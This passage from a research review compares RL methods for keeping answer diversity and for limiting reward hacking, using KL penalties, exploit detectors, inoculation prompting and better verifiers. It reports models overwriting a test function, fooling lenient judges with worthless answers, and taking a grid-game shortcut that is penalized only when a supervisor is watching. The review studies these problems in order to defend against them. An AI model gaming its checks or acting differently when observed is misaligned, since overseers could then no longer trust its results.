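Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to recovery from mistakes. On the mathematics problems, plain GSPO made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and backtrack 80% less often. The bonus fully restored backtracking and brought tentative ideas back to about 60% of their earlier level. But of the 24 successful attempts at the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, just 3 contained the recovery patterns the researchers looked for, so recovery cannot directly account for most of those successes.

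### Training on several reward functions

All the methods so far start from one reward and add something to discourage repetition. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that variety is a sensible response to not knowing exactly what the user wants. Its method, ROSA, samples a group of answers and scores the group under several possible reward functions. In the main version, only the best answer counts toward the group's score under each function.

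Suppose one reward function accepts only answer A, another accepts only B, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Ordinary training favours no particular mixture of A and B, because every mixture earns 0.5 on average. If the model instead gives two answers and is scored on the better one, always answering A still earns 0.5, but an 80/20 mixture earns 0.66 and an even mixture earns 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mixture is the unique optimum whenever the model gives two or more answers and is scored on the best one.

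During training, ROSA credits an answer only if no other answer in the group does equally well under the same reward function. If a group contains six copies of answer A and two of answer B, none gets credit because each has a duplicate. Only B gets credit when there are seven As and one B. The method therefore supports an answer that has almost disappeared from the group without discouraging a common one.

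In a mathematics experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training. In another experiment, a panel of eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution. ROSA coped better with the wrong judges than ordinary training and than two methods that give less credit to answers on which the judges disagree.

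Someone has to supply ROSA's reward functions, and so must know in advance which differences matter. Counting only the best answer can also overstate quality, since an exploit that fools one of eight judges earns full credit from that judge. If an exploit satisfies every reward function, ROSA does not reward keeping any other answer.

### Conflicting results for the same methods

Li et al. and Hu et al. both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same six sets of mathematics problems. Before any training, the model averaged 30.0% in one paper and 26.7% in the other. This 3.3-point gap must come from differences in how the teams tested the model, and it is larger than the gain either team reports for its own method. Comparing scores from different papers therefore cannot establish which method is best.

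Results for the same method also vary between research teams. An entropy-control technique from Cui and colleagues scored 1.1 points above GRPO in the DIVER trials and 0.2 points below it in the DMPO trials, although the two teams may have used different versions. FlowRL scored 2.3 points below GRPO on mathematics in the DMPO trials, and in trials by Sinha and colleagues it found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. Both teams were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune FlowRL carefully.

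Training directly on pass@k produced equally mixed results. It raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.8 points in the DIVER trials. On the optimization problems with images, one version produced more valid solutions than GRPO (62.7% against 55.7%) but had a lower quality ratio (34.8% against 38.4%). On Countdown, training collapsed in every configuration Gai and colleagues tried, possibly because they used only five rollouts per problem.

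Even the loss that these methods are meant to prevent varies between studies. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts, but Gai and colleagues saw this only after more than 2,000. Hu and colleagues found that all the trained models were still ahead at 1,024 attempts on three sets of competition problems.

| Method | What it preserves | Measured gain | Costs and risks |
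|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers | No clear gain in matched trials | Holds back learning; a weak penalty lowered pass@128 in one trial |
| Entropy bonus | Spread over all outputs, right or wrong | Pass@8 on Countdown up 3.4 points | Pass@8 on mathematics down 6.0 points; sensitive to strength; sometimes unstable |
| Inverse probability scaling | Equally rewarded outcomes, in equal shares | Valid answers found on HypoSpace up from 10–32% to 44–90% | Needs a rule for grouping answers; sensitive to group size; promotes rare exploits |
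| Differential smoothing | Rare responses that pass the check | Pass@64 on mathematics up 0.5 to 6.7 points | Two strengths to tune; may favour long answers; promotes rare exploits |
| FlowRL | Answers in proportion to exponentiated reward | Little or none in two rival teams' trials | Must learn a normalizing constant; 2.3 points below GRPO on mathematics in one trial |
| DMPO | Balance among the responses in a group | Quality ratio up 3.8 to 4.7 points; mathematics up 2.0 points | Depends on how it measures the difference; cannot protect answers missing from the group |
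| DIVER | Correct responses with unusual wording or formulas | Mathematics up 2.4 points | Needs safeguards against long, wrong answers; irrelevant formulas can earn a bonus |
| Novelty against a fixed reference | Correct responses that would have surprised the earlier model | Pass@32 on hard mathematics up 7 points | Average score on training puzzles down 7 points; an extra model evaluation for every rollout |
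| ROSA | The best answer under each possible reward function | All four answer lengths kept, with no loss of accuracy | Someone must supply the reward functions; fooling one judge is enough to earn credit |

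## Trials of methods meant to keep exploits out

Most trials of diversity-preserving methods use rewards that go mainly to correct answers. These trials show whether a method keeps several correct answers, but not whether it keeps any when an exploit earns a higher reward. Image generation partly tests this, because its rewards are usually crude and researchers can compare them with quality scores not used in training.

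### Separating the parts of GARDO

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, on two rewards. One measured only whether the image correctly showed the text requested in the prompt. The other, GenEval, checked details such as the number, colour and position of objects. Without a KL penalty, both rewards rose while the images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. This exploit is milder than overwriting a test because the images, though worse, do contain what the reward measures.

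GARDO makes three changes:

- The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. Two other reward models rank the same batch, and the penalty falls on images that rank much higher on the training reward than on the other two.
- The reference model moves. GARDO replaces it with the current policy once the two have drifted a set distance apart, or after 100 steps at most.
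- A diversity term multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so near-duplicates get less reinforcement.

He et al. also ran GARDO without the diversity term. In the table, quality is the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that neither the reward nor the gate used.

| Version | GenEval reward | Quality | Diversity | Text reward | Quality | Diversity |
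|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

(Both GRPO rows leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, which made little difference by itself.)

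With the GenEval reward, unpenalized training lowered quality by 2.79 points. The changed KL penalty recovered 1.70 of those points, and the diversity term recovered another 0.66. With the text reward, the penalty again improved quality more, while the diversity term increased diversity more with both rewards. Rewarding variety therefore helped against this exploit, but less than the penalty did. It may have helped because the degraded images resembled one another. The diversity term would not reduce reinforcement of an exploit that produces varied images.

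The ordinary KL penalty protected quality better than GARDO but reached a lower reward after the same number of steps. GARDO is a better compromise between the two, though its gate needs two additional scores for each image.

Moving the reference also weakens the guarantee, because it mostly limits how fast the policy drifts rather than how far. In the earlier example with honest attempts, an exploit and failures, a fixed reference at β = 0.1 allows 0.03 exploits per honest attempt. If training reached that point, reset the reference and continued, the next optimum would have 0.67 exploits per honest attempt, and the one after that 13.5. When He and colleagues extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and quality fell from 9.75 to 9.51, a small change in the expected direction.

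With another training algorithm, GARDO raised quality from 9.70 to 12.17 while diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6. So a loss of diversity is not a reliable sign that a model has come to rely on an exploit.

### DRIFT, iADD and the price of a KL penalty

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines three ways of preserving variety. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which filters out extreme rewards. It also adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt and adds a reward bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group.

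With an older Stable Diffusion model and PickScore as the reward, DRIFT reached a reward of 0.92, compared with 0.59 for GRPO and 0.62 for GARDO. It also kept more diversity, scoring 0.57, compared with 0.38 for GRPO and 0.46 for GARDO. The model's diversity score before this training was 0.75.

These figures show that a high reward and variety are compatible, but not that DRIFT keeps exploits out, because training maximized the same reward that was used to measure success. Liu and colleagues also compared the images with those of the untrained model, but this comparison cannot separate exploits from real improvements, since both would make the images differ from that model's. They also had to cap the diversity bonus, because noisy, low-quality images can look very diverse.

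*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The score can be high even for a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard when the prompt asks for a chicken playing chess. iADD trains an image model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It trains a few of those steps at first and more later. It also drops unpromising images before they are finished and continues promising ones in several directions.

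Neupane and colleagues report that adding a KL penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking but limited performance. On difficult prompts, 56% of images reached a set reward threshold with the penalty, compared with 78% without it, apparently on the same prompts. They give no exploit rate for either version, so their description is the only evidence for the claim about resistance.

The iADD experiment with furniture layouts has a more independent measure, the share of objects that collide with another. The reward depended on whether a television stand faced a bed and did not account for overlaps. Before training, 54% of objects collided. At the same reward, the figure was 63% after training with an older method and 59% with iADD, so a little over half of the increase remained. iADD also takes more compute. In a comparison on images, it took 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a reward that the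 older method reached in 2.6.

A KL penalty discourages any departure from the original model, so it can suppress new skills as well as new exploits. He et al. trained a model to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on drawing ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. After training, accuracy was 9% with a strong ordinary KL penalty, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

### Penalizing or discarding detected exploits

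The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with the run_tests() loophole also tested remedies, running each one three times. A detector labelled the model's answers during training. In some runs the trainer penalized every flagged answer, and in others it discarded the flagged answers before updating the model.

With a perfect detector, penalizing exploits kept them near 0%, while discarding them left 0.9%. Models trained either way solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Discarding was slightly less effective because it only stops exploits from earning reinforcement. Correct answers that also replaced the test stayed in training, which sustained the habit of replacing it.

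Less accurate detection reduced learning because honest answers were also penalized or discarded. At equal detection accuracy, discarding answers preserved about 2.3 percentage points more programming performance than penalizing them, but it let exploits through more often. Four runs that discarded answers ended with exploit rates above 20%, compared with one that used penalties.

Most runs ended either without exploits or with exploits in 40% to 60% of answers, so averages can mislead. Penalties based on a detector with 90% accuracy left an average exploit rate of 15%, but only one run had failed. Two clean runs and one at 45% would give the same average. In the failed runs, detection also tended to become less accurate as training went on.

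The rewards in the failed run show how a fairly accurate detector can be too weak. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and an honest failure 0.5. The penalty cut the reward for a detected exploit to 0.5, but the 10% of exploits that went undetected still earned 3.5, so the average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. When the model could not solve a problem, an exploit therefore still earned more on average than an honest failure.

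A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered that average to −0.1. An exploit would then score less on average than an honest failure whenever the detector caught more than 75% of exploits. But every correct answer flagged by mistake would also lose 4 points.

### Permitting the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that presents the exploit as acceptable, hoping the model will learn to use it only when it has permission. They remove the instruction before using the model.

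In the LeetCode experiment, some runs had low exploit rates once the instruction was removed, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole and also reduced programming performance the most. Earlier experiments with supervised fine-tuning were more successful. Anthropic has also used the technique to stop reward hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour, rather than to prevent the exploit itself.

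Even when inoculation works, it may do little to preserve intended solutions, because the exploit can still fill the training rollouts and leave the model with less practice at solving problems honestly.

### Improving the check

Making the reward more accurate addresses the cause of exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as judges of medical and scientific answers. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of decisions and the stronger one on 92%. Training with the stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria newly credited to answers, although that share did not grow.

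The number of errors left in a verifier is a poor guide to the danger they pose. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two corrections to a verifier can remove the same number of errors yet lead to true accuracies that differ by up to 38 percentage points.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket, and offers a way to estimate which of these errors matter. It defines a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded copies per training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A pattern produced half as often but accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so the first pattern should spread sooner even though the judge accepts a smaller share of its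 copies.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 such patterns at different rates and then trained it with GRPO. In all 12 main runs where an exploit spread, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern to spread in only 6 of those runs. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time another spread.

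A reward can also favour intended solutions without listing exploits. The method in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) requires an answer to pass the verifier and also rewards it for resembling human work. On bug fixing, models trained this way made edits close in size to human ones, while models trained on the verifier alone were the most accurate but made larger edits. Such a reward should discourage exploits that look unlike human solutions, but it could also discourage correct solutions that no human would write.

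### Three strategies compared

| Strategy | Does it lower exploits? | Does it keep correct answers? | Does it need knowledge of the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing all change, as with a KL penalty | Yes if strong enough; a weak penalty may do nothing | Keeps those the model already gives, but slows the learning of new ones | Not to apply it, but choosing a safe strength requires the exploit's reward and initial rarity |
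| Rewarding variety | Sometimes, as in GARDO; it can also reward a rare exploit | Can keep rare ones, alongside the exploit | No, but the measure of variety must separate the exploit from intended solutions |
| Adding information about which answers are right | Yes, with the largest measured reductions | Yes if the information is accurate; errors cost learning | Detectors usually do; hidden tests and audits need only a way to judge correctness |

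Slowing change is most useful when someone is watching the run and can stop it. It requires a stronger penalty than the one that failed in Wu and Tang's experiments.

Rewarding variety has the weakest case as a defence. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes encouraging variety only among answers that the verifier accepts. Like differential smoothing, this would also encourage exploits that pass. Program searches have also found exploits even when they kept many separate populations, called islands.

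Of the three, only information about correctness can lead training to favour the intended solution over an exploit that earns the same reward. This information need not cover every answer, since the correction that Moya and colleagues tested worked with audits of a quarter of accepted responses.

### Does more exploration find exploits sooner?

A method that makes a model try more unusual answers could also make it find an exploit earlier. No experiment published in 2026 appears to isolate this effect. Such an experiment would need to keep the model, the loophole and the number of samples fixed, vary only how much the model explores, and record when the exploit first appears and when it becomes dominant.

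Research on exposure gives some support to the worry that exploration can make exploits spread faster. Lyu and colleagues found that the time until an exploit spread was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. If exploration doubled the chance of producing the exploit and changed nothing else, the exploit should spread in about half the time. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem can make an exploit take over sooner, which is consistent with this, although larger groups also mean more samples.

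Exploration may, however, uncover correct answers to hard problems, and these compete with the exploit. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploits spread only on problems that the model seldom solved. Exploration that helped the model solve such problems could therefore delay an exploit or prevent its spread.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, training Qwen2.5 models to play simple grid games. In one game, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden score always counts it as a violation. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question obvious moves made it explore more at first. The model still found the shortcut and settled on it, but later than with the ordinary prompt.

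Exploration delayed this exploit, but the exploit was so easy to find that the test provides little evidence about obscure ones. An entropy bonus was no more useful. At a strength of 0.01, the models adopted the same exploits, and at 0.1, their outputs became incoherent.

In another game, the models stepped back and forth over a single rewarded square and never tried the intended solution, which was to complete laps. The larger models earned about 22 points this way, when laps could have earned about 50. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy bonus varies individual words, whereas finding the laps would have required sticking with a different plan for many moves.
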